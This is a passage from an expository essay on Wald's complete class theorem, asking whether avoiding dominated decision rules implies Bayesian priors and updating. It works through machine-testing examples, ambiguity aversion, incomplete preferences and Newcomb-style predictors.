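One plan is to plant corn in the first field, soy in the second and nothing in the third, which earns 1 in either state. The farmer has then chosen corn over soy, soy over nothing, and nothing over corn, which is a cycle. No other deterministic plan does better in both states, so Manski counts this plan as rational and concludes that dominance does not require transitive choices.

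But the farmer could also plant soy in the second field and corn in the third, and toss a coin to decide between corn and soy for the first. His expected profit is then 1.5 in either state. Once he may randomise and cares about expected profit, dominance alone excludes the circular plan. (If he cares about the worst profit he could actually end up with, the coin doesn't help, because the new plan sometimes earns 0.)

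Demski's reply doesn't answer the other half of Manski's objection. In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski (2019) writes that there is "no clearly best way" to choose among undominated actions, and describes three criteria that people use. One can maximise the average outcome using subjective probabilities for the states, maximise the worst outcome, or minimise the greatest *regret*, meaning the gap between what one gets and the best one could have got in that state. Under the theorem's conditions, any undominated rule that these criteria produce has a supporting prior, so the theorem can't be a reason to use the first criterion instead of the others.

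The theorem also involves some hypothetical cases, because risk averages over all the observations an agent might make. Once the alarm has sounded, what the operator would have done after silence no longer affects her loss, but it still affects how her rule compares with others. Manski notes that many Bayesians reject this kind of average when they assess evidence, because they hold that only the data actually observed should matter.

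### From planning to updating

The fourth step of the argument also includes updating. This part follows from the algebra of average risk, if we grant the prior. Let $m(x) = \sum_\theta \pi(\theta) P(x \mid \theta)$ be the probability of observation $x$ under the prior. By Bayes' theorem, $\pi(\theta) P(x \mid \theta) = m(x)\, \pi(\theta \mid x)$, where $\pi(\theta \mid x)$ is the updated probability of the state. Substituting this into the average risk of a rule and changing the order of the sums gives

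$$r(\pi, \delta) = \sum_\theta \pi(\theta) \sum_x P(x \mid \theta)\, L(\theta, \delta(x)) = \sum_x m(x) \Big[ \sum_\theta \pi(\theta \mid x)\, L(\theta, \delta(x)) \Big].$$

The bracket is the expected loss of the chosen action after observing $x$. The action $\delta(x)$ appears only in the bracket for $x$, so the agent can choose it without considering what she would do after any other observation. The total is as low as possible exactly when every bracket with $m(x) > 0$ is as low as possible. So a rule is Bayes-optimal for a prior if and only if, after each observation with positive probability, it takes an action with the lowest expected loss under the updated probabilities, or randomises only among such actions.

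The minimax rule for the machine meets this condition under its supporting prior of 1/2. After an alarm, stopping has the lower expected loss. After silence, the two actions tie, so the choice between them can be randomized.

Observations with probability zero are an exception. Suppose the machine also has a red lamp that can light only if there is a fault. An operator who is certain that the machine is sound gives a lit lamp probability zero, so Bayes' theorem would require her to divide by zero. Her response to the lamp doesn't affect her average risk, so she can minimise that risk even if she plans to run the machine when the lamp lights. Yet a plan to stop it would do better if there is a fault and equally well if there isn't. A full-support prior avoids the problem because it gives positive probability to every observation that is possible in some state.

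The derivation concerns a plan the agent makes before the evidence arrives. Someone who carries out a Bayes-optimal plan acts as an updating Bayesian would, whether or not she revises any beliefs. If she has a prior, the result also guarantees that she will not want to abandon the plan, since the action she planned is still her best one afterwards.

An agent without a prior has no such guarantee. Suppose the operator applies the minimax criterion to her choice between running and stopping only after seeing the test result. If she stops the machine with probability $s$, her expected loss is $s$ if it is sound and $4(1 - s)$ if it is faulty. Her worst-case expected loss is lowest at $s = 0.8$, whatever the test showed. She therefore ignores the test, and her risk is 0.8 in both states. She could have had a risk of 0.5 in both by planning ahead.

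The same conflict arises for people who can't settle on one prior and instead use a set of them, guarding against the worst case. Lim's *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) gives the example of an official considering a new policy. A study will indicate whether the policy did good or harm elsewhere, which are equally probable. Its effect here has the same sign, but the size could be anything from 1 to 3. Under each of the official's priors, the average effect here is zero, so the average benefit if the policy works equals the average harm if it doesn't. The priors differ only in the size of that average benefit or harm.

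If the study indicates the truth with probability 0.8, approving the policy whatever the study finds has an expected loss of 0 under every prior in the set. But suppose the official waits for the study, updates every prior, and then considers the worst of them. After bad news, the worst prior is the one with an average effect of 3, and the expected loss is 1.8. After good news, the worst is the one with an average effect of 1, and the expected loss is −0.6. These average to 0.6, so she now rates approval as worse than rejection, which always has a loss of 0.

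No single prior in her set produces both of those worst cases. Lim treats the plan made in advance as the benchmark, and shows that waiting introduces beliefs from outside the original set unless that set has a special structure. Updating is therefore good advice for someone with one prior, but someone who updates a whole set of priors and assumes the worst may reverse an earlier decision.

### A different prior for each problem

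The operator who uses the minimax rule finds it by making her risks in the two states equal, without asking how probable a fault is. As Manski observes in the 2019 paper, a rule in Wald's sense only has to connect data to actions, and the user need not draw any conclusion about the state before acting. An onlooker can calculate the supporting prior of 1/2 afterwards.

A change in the stakes makes this visible. Suppose the loss from running a faulty machine rises from 4 to 8. If the operator stops after an alarm, and stops with probability $b$ after silence, her risks are now

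$$R(\text{sound}) = 0.2 + 0.8b, \qquad R(\text{faulty}) = 1.6 - 1.6b.$$

They both equal 2/3 when $b = 7/12$. To randomise after silence, she must find running and stopping equally good, which now requires the probability of a fault to be 1/9. Silence divides the odds of a fault by four, so the odds before the test must have been 1 to 2. The supporting prior has therefore fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the machine and the test are the same and there is no new evidence.

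The prior also responds to costs in a way that would be strange for a belief. If running a faulty machine costs $C$, the supporting prior of the minimax rule is $4/(4 + C)$ for any $C$ above 1, so the probability of a fault falls as its cost rises. In Wald's game this prior is Nature's strategy. If faults are very expensive and fairly common, the statistician can stop every machine, so Nature does her the most harm by making faults rarer. An operator who really had a prior of 1/2 would respond to the higher cost by always stopping.

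Replacing the test has a similar effect. Suppose the loss is 4 again, but a new test gives an alarm with probability 0.9 if the machine is faulty and 0.6 if it is sound. Silence then has probability 0.1 if the machine is faulty and 0.4 if it is sound, so it is four times as probable from a sound machine, as it was with the old test. The new minimax rule always runs the machine after silence, and stops it after an alarm with probability 20/21. Its supporting prior is 1/7. With the old test, the operator sometimes stopped the machine after silence, although silence was equally strong evidence that the machine was sound.

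This affects another conclusion Rougier draws from the theorem, that admissible rules obey the *likelihood principle* because Bayes-optimal rules do. The principle requires an agent to respond the same way to two observations whose likelihoods are proportional across the states, even if they come from different experiments. Rougier's proof for Bayes-optimal rules uses the same prior in both experiments, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a shared prior. The operator's minimax rules for the two tests are both admissible, but together they violate the principle.

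A defender of the argument can reply that the operator errs by treating each problem separately. Suppose one machine has two jobs, and running it with a fault would bring a loss of 4 on the first and 8 on the second. The operator runs the original test once, then decides about both jobs before starting either. If she uses a separate minimax rule for each job, her total risk is 0.5 + 0.67, or about 1.17, in both states. The first rule is optimal only for a prior of 1/2 and the second only for a prior of 1/3, so no single prior makes both optimal. The theorem then implies that some other plan dominates this pair of rules.

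One such plan follows the test on the first job. On the second, it always stops after an alarm and stops with probability 5/6 after silence. Its total risk is about 1.07 in both states. With a single test result, this is the minimax rule for the two jobs combined, and its supporting prior is 1/3. Dominance therefore requires one consistent prior across decisions, provided that they depend on the same unknown state and the agent adds up their losses.

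In his review of Wald's book, as Giocoli recounts, Savage suggested that one might regard a person's entire existence as a single decision to live by certain maxims. An undominated plan for a whole life would then have a single prior supporting all its choices. Savage called the idea "manifestly far-fetched", but thought it drew attention to the value of treating large decision problems as wholes. Nobody plans on that scale, and an agent who decides one problem at a time can follow an undominated rule in each without having a single prior that fits them all.

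### Probabilities and stakes

Even one plan for a whole life would not reveal what the agent believes. Multiply every loss in state $\theta$ by a positive number $c(\theta)$, which may differ from state to state. Dominance compares rules only within a state, so exactly the same rules dominate one another as before. The supporting priors do change, because

$$\sum_\theta \pi(\theta)\, R(\theta, \delta) = \sum_\theta \frac{\pi(\theta)}{c(\theta)}\; c(\theta)\, R(\theta, \delta).$$

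If the losses in each state $\theta$ are multiplied by $c(\theta) > 0$, a rule that was optimal for $\pi$ becomes optimal for the prior proportional to $\pi(\theta)/c(\theta)$. When the losses from a faulty machine double, following the test remains undominated, but it is now optimal for prior probabilities of a fault between 1/33 and 1/3, rather than between 1/17 and 1/2. The minimax operator's prior fell from 1/2 to 1/3 for the same reason.

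So an observer can learn from a rule at most the product of a state's probability and the size of what is at stake there. An operator who thinks faults have a probability of 1/2 and assigns them a loss of 4 chooses just as she would if she thought their probability was 1/3 and assigned them a loss of 8. An observer who wants to infer her beliefs from her choices must already know how her losses in one state compare with her losses in the other. Knowing the losses in money is not enough, because the same sum can matter more to her in one state than in the other, for example if a fault would also put her out of work.

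The problem is worse in the version of the theorem that Demski builds from weaker assumptions. There the agent starts with only a ranking of options in each state, and Demski uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to turn each ranking into numbers. That theorem fixes the numbers except for their zero and unit, which can be chosen separately for each state. Changing the unit in one state changes the prior but not the agent's preferences. Demski remarks that the complete class theorem is really about compromise between different preference relations. The weights in such a compromise need not be probabilities, as Harsanyi's theorem about groups had already shown.

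Adding a constant to all the losses in one state doesn't change which rules dominate others or which priors support each rule, but it can change what a minimax agent does. Suppose every faulty machine also brings a repair bill of 1, whatever the operator decides. Her risk when the machine is faulty is then at least 1, and it is exactly 1 only if she always stops the machine, so the minimax rule is to stop every machine and ignore the test. An agent who chose by weighing probabilities would have no reason to react to a bill she can't affect.

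Savage objected to Wald's minimax rule because in some problems no amount of experimentation would change the action it selects. He instead measured loss as regret, which subtracts the loss that no available action could have avoided.

### Ambiguity aversion

Economists have asked whether observers could ever tell a Bayesian from someone who only behaves like one. Many people seem to dislike *ambiguity*, or Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty to which they can't assign definite probabilities. In *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, Kuzmics (2017) calls anyone who makes decisions in Wald's way a "Waldian". A Waldian's preferences may conflict with expected utility, but she always chooses as if she were maximising it. Kuzmics stresses that this holds even if she uses the minimax rule.

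In *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022) explain why with a variant of a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 49 white balls and 51 black ones. A second holds 100 balls, each white or black, in unknown proportions. A person can bet on drawing white from the first urn, or on drawing either white or black from the second. All three bets have the same prize.

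Someone who picks the known urn has a 49% chance of winning. Any prior over the contents of the other urn gives at least one of its two colours a probability of 50% or more, so no prior makes her choice optimal. Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961 that she could toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on from the unknown urn. Her chance of winning would be exactly 50%, however many balls of each colour it held. If she is allowed to toss the coin and still picks the known urn, she is following a dominated rule. If she tosses the coin and bets accordingly, her choice is optimal for a prior that treats the two colours as equally probable, even if she did so because she had no idea what was in the urn.

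Financial economists have used ambiguity aversion to explain why many people trade so little. Suppose an asset will be worth either −1 or 1, and an investor may buy or sell up to one unit. She thinks the probability of the higher value is somewhere between 1/4 and 3/4, and judges each trade by its worst expected result. She therefore refuses to trade at any price between −0.5 and 0.5. A Bayesian who is indifferent to risk would buy below some price and sell above it, and would be willing to abstain only at that price. So an observer who knows the investor's attitude to risk can detect her ambiguity aversion when she trades at known prices.

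Greinecker and Kuzmics show that the difference disappears if investors place *limit orders*, which specify in advance what to buy or sell at each price. For example, if the price is equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 1, whatever the asset is worth, an order that abstains between −0.5 and 0.5 has a lower expected gain than one that buys at every price below 0 and sells at every price above it. The second order makes an extra purchase, at an average price of −0.25, and an extra sale, at an average price of 0.25, each a quarter of the time. Because the two are equally likely, the asset's value cancels out, and the extra trades add an expected gain of 0.125 whether the asset is worth −1 or 1.

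The order that abstains is therefore dominated even without a coin, because random variation in the price has the same effect. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove that, in a much wider class of markets and for most standard models of ambiguity aversion, any limit order that an ambiguity-averse investor would choose is also optimal for some expected-utility maximiser with the same attitude to risk. If the investor works with a closed, convex set of probability distributions and prefers one order to another whenever every distribution in the set favours it, then some distribution in that set rationalises her choice.

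This supports the as-if claim, since the investor's behaviour becomes Bayesian when she has every opportunity to avoid dominated choices. But it doesn't make her a Bayesian, because once she learned the price she might well want to cancel the order, which a Bayesian would not.

The rationalising belief can also be unlike anything she thinks. If she is allowed to suspect any connection between price and value, she may refuse to trade at any price between −1 and 1 because she feels she knows nothing about the market. That order is optimal for someone who trusts the market enough to be confident that the price always equals the asset's expected value.

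### Choosing against one's own beliefs

Conversely, an agent can have probabilities and ignore them. Suppose a farmer cares only about how many apples she gets. On a normal farm, planting apples yields ten apples and planting carrots yields none. On a strange farm the seeds are switched, so planting apples yields no apples and planting carrots yields five. She is 99% sure her farm is normal, but she plants carrots anyway.

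Her expected harvest is 0.05 apples, when it could have been 9.9. Yet planting carrots is undominated, because no other choice does as well on the strange farm. It is also Bayes-optimal for any prior that gives the strange farm a probability of at least 2/3. By the theorem, some prior supports her choice, but it isn't the prior she has. Criticising her choice therefore requires a further premise, that people should choose according to their own probabilities.

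Here we need only a fairly weak premise, Manski's requirement that an agent who uses probabilities also avoid *stochastically dominated* actions. An action is stochastically dominated if another gives at least as high a probability of exceeding every level of welfare, and a higher probability for some level. By the farmer's own probabilities, planting apples gives her a 99% chance of ten apples, while planting carrots gives a 1% chance of five. Planting apples therefore stochastically dominates planting carrots, so she should plant apples whether or not she maximises expected utility.

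Settling the machine operator's problem requires a stronger premise. If she is certain that one machine in ten is faulty, always running the machine gives her a 90% chance of no loss and a 10% chance of losing 4. Following the test gives her an 80% chance of no loss, an 18% chance of losing 1 and a 2% chance of losing 4. Neither option stochastically dominates the other, since the first is more likely to avoid any loss and the second is more likely to avoid a large one. On Manski's view she may rationally choose either. She has to follow the test only if she must minimise expected loss, which is 0.26 if she follows the test and 0.4 if she always runs the machine. The complete class theorem doesn't establish that requirement.

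One could answer that the farmer isn't really 99% sure, because her planting shows what she believes. Savage wanted to measure personal probability by choices in roughly this way. If we define probability like this, it is much easier to get from "she acts as if she has this probability" to "she has it". But the conclusion then tells us nothing about how she thinks, and we still can't separate her probabilities from her stakes by looking at her choices.

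Manski takes the opposite view, that probabilities are states of mind that people use to make choices. He cites the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who pointed out that a person bets on a team because she believes it will win, and doesn't infer that belief from her bets. If that is right, an undominated rule is evidence of a prior only when there is independent reason to think a prior produced it.

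## What does the theorem assume before it starts?

Wald's proof begins with a list of risks for every rule. Writing this list requires assuming that the agent scores outcomes with numbers, that the observations have known probabilities, and that the state does not depend on which rule she adopts. Applying the theorem to rational agents also requires assuming that she can compare whole plans in advance without spending time or effort. Each of these assumptions can be disputed.

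### A number for every outcome

*On expected utility, part 4*, an informal essay explaining the theorem, points out that the theorem takes a utility function as given. Utilities are numbers, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. So within each state the agent must have *complete* preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

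Suppose someone has two job offers, one near her parents and one that is more interesting but far away, and she prefers neither. Then the nearby employer offers another 100 a year. If she had been indifferent between the jobs, she would now prefer the nearby one. Many people would still prefer neither, although they would prefer the nearby job with the extra 100 to the same job without it. Such a person has a *preferential gap* between the two jobs, and no numbers can represent her preferences. The nearby job must score higher with the extra money than without it, so the distant job can't equal both scores. But if it differs from either, the numbers represent a preference she doesn't have.

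The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that the theorem therefore doesn't apply to such a person. People cite it to show that any agent whose choices don't maximise expected utility will follow a dominated rule, but it shows this only for agents whose preferences are complete and transitive. (Preferences are transitive if someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C.) An agent with gaps in her preferences doesn't have the preferences of an expected-utility maximiser, but the theorem gives no reason to think she does worse than she could.

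Some defenders reply that every theorem has conditions and a short summary can leave some of them out. They and Thornley agree on the mathematics, but Thornley objects that completeness is a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish, so assuming it leaves much of the conclusion unproven.

According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the most extensive attempt to find another justification for completeness is Johan Gustafsson's. He defends completeness with a money pump, then relies on completeness to argue for transitivity and the other axioms of expected utility. In the job example, A is the nearby job with the extra money, A− is the same job without it, and B is the distant job. Someone who holds A gets the chance to swap it for B, and then to swap B for A−. She has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, so she may accept both swaps. She would then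 have A− when she could have kept A.

But she doesn't have to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that she never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. Under this policy, once she has swapped A for B, she refuses to swap B for A−. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she has no preference between B and A−.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns the policy into a general rule. At each point, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable to her at that moment, rules out any that was worse than another of them at an earlier point, and picks any of the rest. Petersen proves that an agent who follows this rule never carries out a plan that is strictly worse than another available one. The proof also covers uncertain events, as long as she knows which choices she may face, and it doesn't require transitivity. Bradley (2015), in *A Note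 on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, had argued that rationality demands neither completeness nor transitivity, only *Suzumura consistency*, which forbids any cycle that contains a strict preference. Preferences that meet this condition can always be extended to complete and transitive ones without contradicting the original preferences.

Another reply is that observers see only choices, so they can't tell someone who refuses A− because she once turned down A from someone who prefers B to A−. John Wentworth, who with David Lorell had argued that gaps in preferences lead agents into dominated strategies, made a similar point in a comment on Petersen's post. As he understood the rule, the agent somehow picks a plan at the start, then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan.

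Petersen compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can tell where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off the other way. Unexpected offers are more troublesome. If the job-seeker turns down A for B and is then unexpectedly offered A−, her policy makes her refuse it, so in practice the gap between B and A− has closed. Petersen proves a limit on how many gaps can close this way. Suppose the options fall into groups, and she can compare any two options within a group but none across groups. Then the choice stays open between at least as many options as there are groups. Here A and A− form one group and B another, and she can still choose either A or B.

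Suppose the job-seeker scores each offer for her life outside work and for the work itself. A gets 8 and 2, A− gets 7 and 2, and B gets 3 and 6. She prefers one offer to another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. If each pair of a state and a score has its own coordinate, the hyperplane argument still gives supporting weights for any undominated plan. Here, A has the highest weighted score if life outside work has a weight above 4/9, B has the highest if the weight is below 4/9, and A− never has the highest.

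Each of her undominated plans therefore maximises expected utility for some way of filling the gaps in her preferences, though separate decisions may require different weights. Nau (2006) derives a similar result from axioms in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*. Without completeness, a person's preferences correspond to a convex set of expected utilities, in which the value of an outcome may vary with the state. So Thornley is right that avoiding dominated plans gives her no reason to fill the gaps, even though any one undominated plan can be described as if it maximised expected utility.

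Even an agent with complete preferences may not be describable by a loss function. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes that an instruction to shut down should have *lexical priority* over a robot's other tasks. The robot would compare plans by obedience first and use its other work only to break ties. No ordinary loss function has this effect, because however large a loss it assigned to disobedience, the robot would still accept a small enough probability of disobeying in order to get more work done.

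### Probabilities before the prior

Risk is an average, so calculating it requires probabilities for the observations and, if the agent randomises, for her own coin flips. Demski finds this strange, because an argument that agents should use probabilities shouldn't assume any probabilistic beliefs at the start.

He removes the likelihoods by treating noise as part of the state. The operator then considers four states: sound with an alarm, sound with silence, faulty with an alarm, and faulty with silence. Each state fixes the observation, so every likelihood is 0 or 1. This step needs no new proof because the theorem already covers such likelihoods. The supporting prior now assigns probabilities to all four states, and the reliability of the test becomes one of the operator's opinions. Her probability of an alarm given a fault is the prior probability of "faulty with an alarm" divided by the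 prior probability of a fault. The drawback is that fewer rules are dominated.

The coins are harder to remove, because the proof needs them to make the risk set convex. Demski starts by using von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to derive the losses from the agent's ranking of options in each state. That theorem assumes completeness, transitivity and two other conditions. *Independence* means that if the agent prefers A to B, it still does when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third option, C. *Continuity* means that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it ranks some mixture of A and C above B and some other mixture of them below B.

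The proof of this theorem is secure, since *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalises it in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. But the theorem is about preferences between lotteries, and jessicata pointed out in the comments that such preferences already involve probabilities. Demski replied that he still assumes probabilities for the coins at this stage and removes them only later.

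To do so, he divides each state into smaller ones according to how the coins land. Independence should then follow from avoiding dominated options. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, but chooses coffee on heads and water on tails over tea on heads and water on tails. This violates independence. Once heads and tails belong to different states, her choice is worse in the heads states and the same in the tails states, so it is dominated.

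Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, prove a related result, that one of Savage's axioms is equivalent to a dominance condition. The axiom requires that a preference between two acts depend only on the states in which the acts differ. The equivalence gives anyone who accepts dominance a reason to accept the axiom, but it also makes any doubt about the axiom a reason to doubt dominance when coin flips count as states.

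Suppose a parent has one toy and two children. He doesn't mind which child gets it, but he would rather toss a coin than give it to the elder. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, one child gets the toy under either plan, so comparing the plans state by state shows no difference between them. He prefers the toss because the plan as a whole is fairer. We could count fairness as part of the outcome, so that getting the toy after a fair toss differs from just getting it. But then the value of what happens after heads depends on what would have happened after tails, and dominance no longer implies independence.

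Demski also drops continuity, using a theorem by Marcus Pivato about preferences over infinite products. Some utilities may then be infinite, which allows preferences like the robot's. Demski only briefly sketches the steps about independence and continuity in the 2018 post, and says there that a detailed write-up will follow.

The sketch also leaves a problem with the coin toss. Demski's middle option, worth 2 in both worlds, was dominated because a coin toss between the lopsided options was worth 5.5 on average. If the result of the toss is part of the state, the payoffs are no longer averaged. The toss gives 10 after one result and 1 after the other, and because 1 is less than 2, the middle option is undominated again. To average the payoffs, the agent must treat heads and tails as interchangeable, so that a gain after one cancels an equal loss after the other. This is a modest assumption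 about a coin, but it is very close to giving each result a probability of one half.

It may be better to admit the assumption. According to *On expected utility, part 4*, nearly everyone accepts standard probabilities for coins, urns and spinning wheels, but people doubt that probabilities make sense for questions such as whether a human will walk on Mars before 2100. If so, the theorem can assume probabilities for coins and still be informative, because it extends them to the disputed questions.

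The essay describes a direct way to make that extension. You choose between winning a prize if someone walks on Mars by then and winning it if you draw a red ball from an urn with a known fraction of red balls. Your probability is the fraction at which you are indifferent between the two. This works only if you would want the prize equally in both cases, so the problem of separating probabilities from stakes remains.

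### When the state depends on the rule

Comparing two rules state by state assumes that the choice of rule doesn't affect which state occurs. Suppose maintaining a machine costs 1 and a breakdown costs 10. Skipping maintenance saves 1 whether or not the machine breaks down, so it appears to dominate maintenance. But if maintenance lowers the probability of a breakdown from 0.5 to 0.05, it reduces the expected cost from 5 to 1.5.

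The mistake is in the choice of states. A better list would include "breaks down only if nobody maintains it", and in that state maintenance saves 9. Skipping maintenance no longer dominates once the states describe how the machine would respond to each action.

This remedy is harder to apply to Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) describes a player, Alice, who faces two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains $1 million if a predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both.

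| Choice | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each state, so it is the only Bayes-optimal choice under every prior over the two states. Yet if the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who take one box win $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for players who take both.

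Someone who takes one box can accept the theorem but deny that the table describes her problem, since whether the box is full is correlated with her choice. She could instead use states that describe how the predictor responds to each rule. If the predictor is certain to be right, there is only one such state, in which taking one box wins $1 million and taking both wins $1,000, so taking one box dominates. Her opponents reply that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and she can't change that now. Both sides can avoid rules they consider dominated, but they disagree about what the states are, which the theorem takes as given.

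Hoang studies a less than perfect predictor. From its data, it estimates the probability $\omega$ that Alice will take one box, and it then fills the opaque box with that probability. Suppose she compares her expected winnings given each choice. Taking one box is better if

$$E[\omega \mid \text{one box}] - E[\omega \mid \text{both boxes}] > \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.001.$$

If the predictor has no information about her that she lacks, she can work out its estimate herself. Her choice then gives her no further information about the estimate, so the left side is 0 and she should take both boxes. If the predictor knows almost everything about her, the left side is close to 1 and she should take one box. With these prizes, she should take one box if the estimate is, on average, more than a tenth of a percentage point higher when she takes one than when she takes both.

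Predictors can also make the proof itself fail. Suppose there are two closed boxes, and the predictor puts a prize in whichever box Alice is less likely to choose, or in the first if both are equally likely. If she is certain to choose a particular box, she wins nothing. If she tosses a fair coin, she wins half the time. This could not happen in Wald's setting, where the risk of a mixture is the weighted average of the risks of the rules it mixes. Here a mixture of two rules that never win can win, so the risk set need not be convex, and the hyperplane argument requires convexity.

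Hoang extends the example to $n$ boxes. A player who isn't certain what she will choose must then assign probability at least $1 - 1/n$ to making a choice that is bad by her own estimate. With ten boxes, that probability is at least 90%.

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, avoids this result because he defined its environment so that the reward for an action cannot depend on how likely AIXI was to take it. Real agents have no such guarantee, since they are part of a world in which others can study them.

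In the comments on his post, Demski mentions Scott Garrabrant's broader worry that dominance arguments may fail once one properly accounts for what an agent controls, though Demski wasn't sure this made sense. Bargaining may be an example. A person who accepts any deal better than nothing may encourage others to offer her very little. If she sometimes refuses such deals, she gives up an improvement each time but may get better offers as a result.

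For many statistical problems the assumption is harmless. For example, whether a machine is faulty doesn't depend on whether its operator plans to trust the test. The assumption is less safe when the agent is uncertain about people or programs that can predict the agent's rule.

### The cost of finding a better rule

The machine operator had four deterministic rules to compare. With ten sensors, each either silent or sounding an alarm, she would have 1,024 possible observations and $2^{1024}$ rules, a number with 309 digits.

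A prior shortens the search, because the operator can wait for the observation and then choose the best action. But Hoang notes that Bayes' theorem can be hard to compute, and that no computer can carry out its most general form, which covers all computable theories. The operator would also have to make sure that her list of states included the true one.

Finding a better rule can therefore add more loss than it removes. When the operator used a separate minimax rule for each of two jobs, her total risk was about 1.17 in both states, and a joint plan reduced it to about 1.07. Suppose the joint plan takes an afternoon to work out, and she counts the lost afternoon as a loss of 0.2. If she faces the two jobs only once, her total expected loss is about 1.17 with the dominated pair of rules and 1.27 with the joint plan, in either state. If the same jobs come up every week, the joint plan comes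 out ahead in the third week. In practice, she also wouldn't know how much the plan would reduce her risk when she decided whether to work it out.

The natural reply is to count the work of calculation as part of the loss. Each option then consists of a rule and the work of finding and applying it, and the joint plan no longer dominates the pair of minimax rules. The theorem still applies if there are finitely many states and the operator can choose among these options at random.

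But the argument for updating no longer works. It divided the average risk into a separate term for each observation, and a loss that depends on the whole plan can't be divided this way. Suppose one machine in ten is faulty, and the alarm is one of many noises in the factory. Learning to recognise it adds a loss of 0.2. Following the test then has an average loss of 0.26 + 0.2 = 0.46, compared with 0.4 for always running the machine. The operator's best plan is therefore to run the machine even when the alarm sounds, although by Bayes' theorem stopping would then be the better action.

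The operator also faces a regress. To find the best option, she must compare the options, and comparing them takes time and effort. If she takes that time and effort into account too, she has a larger problem to solve. An outsider with unlimited time could work out which option was best for her, but she may have no practical way to find out.

Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Inference*, prove a complete class theorem in which rules compete on simplicity as well as performance. A rule in their setting turns a signal $s$ into a forecast $y$. Its complexity is the *mutual information* $I$ between the two, which is zero if the forecast ignores the signal and grows as the forecast responds to it more closely. One rule dominates another if it has at least as high an expected utility and at most as much complexity, and is strictly better on one of them. For forecasts of finitely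 many outcomes, the rules that maximise

$$E[U(s, y)] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\, I$$

for some positive $\lambda$ form an essentially complete class. After the signal $s$, such a rule gives the forecast $y$ with probability proportional to $q(y)\, e^{\lambda U(s,y)}$, where $q(y)$ is how often it gives that forecast overall. If $\lambda$ is large, complexity is cheap and the rule nearly always picks one of the best forecasts. If $\lambda$ is small, it often picks a worse one, because a closer response to the signal would cost more than it was worth.

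This theorem measures complexity by information rather than computing time. It takes the probabilities of the signals as given, so it doesn't show where a prior comes from. But it does change which rules are ruled out. If the machine operator chose her actions by the same formula, she would randomise both after an alarm and after silence, unless she always took the same action. Every rule that randomises after both is dominated in the original problem, which has no penalty for complexity.

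## What does the theorem rule out when any prior is allowed?

What the theorem rules out depends on the list of states. In the machine operator's original problem, with two states and a test of known reliability, no prior supports doing the opposite of what the test indicates, or randomising both when the alarm sounds and when it doesn't. The theorem rules out nothing if the list of states is long enough, because every rule is then undominated and has a supporting prior.

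### A state for every rule

Every deterministic rule is admissible if there are finitely many of them and each has a state in which its risk is lower than that of all the others.

To prove it, take a rule $\delta$ and the state $\theta$ in which it is the unique best. Any alternative is either another deterministic rule or a mixture that follows some other deterministic rule with positive probability. The mixture's risk in $\theta$ is a weighted average of the risks of the rules it mixes. None of these is below $R(\theta, \delta)$ and at least one is above it. So every alternative has a higher risk than $\delta$ in $\theta$, and none can dominate it. ∎

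Supporting priors are also easy to find, because a prior can put nearly all its probability on $\theta$. If $\delta$ beats every other deterministic rule by at least $g$ in state $\theta$, and no such rule beats $\delta$ by more than $M$ in any other state, then $\delta$ is uniquely optimal whenever the probability of $\theta$ is above $M/(M+g)$.

For example, suppose the operator applies one rule to two machines, one with its alarm on and one with its alarm off, and adds up the losses. There are four states, because each machine may be sound or faulty. If only the machine with its alarm on is faulty, following the test has no loss and every other deterministic rule has some. If only the silent machine is faulty, doing the opposite of the test is uniquely best. "Always run" is best if both machines are sound, and "always stop" is best if both are faulty. By the lemma, all four rules are admissible.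 For doing the opposite, $g$ is 1 and $M$ is 5, so that rule is uniquely optimal under any prior that gives a probability above 5/6 to the state where only the silent machine is faulty.

The lemma doesn't cover randomised rules. Suppose three rules have losses of (0, 10, 10), (10, 0, 10) and (1, 1, 0) in three states. Each rule has a strictly lower loss than the other two in one state, but tossing a fair coin to choose between the first two gives expected losses of (5, 5, 10), and the third rule dominates that mixture.

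### The machine with its reading in the state

With a single machine, we can make even the randomised rules undominated by including the test's reading in the state, which is how Demski removed the likelihoods from the theorem's assumptions. The deterministic rules then have these risks:

| Rule | Sound, alarm | Faulty, alarm | Sound, quiet | Faulty, quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
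| Always stop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Follow the test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Do the opposite of the test | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The lemma doesn't apply here, because two rules always tie for best in each state. The state fixes the reading, so what a rule would do after the other reading makes no difference. But a rule is still admissible if it does better than each rival in some state, which can be a different state for each rival.

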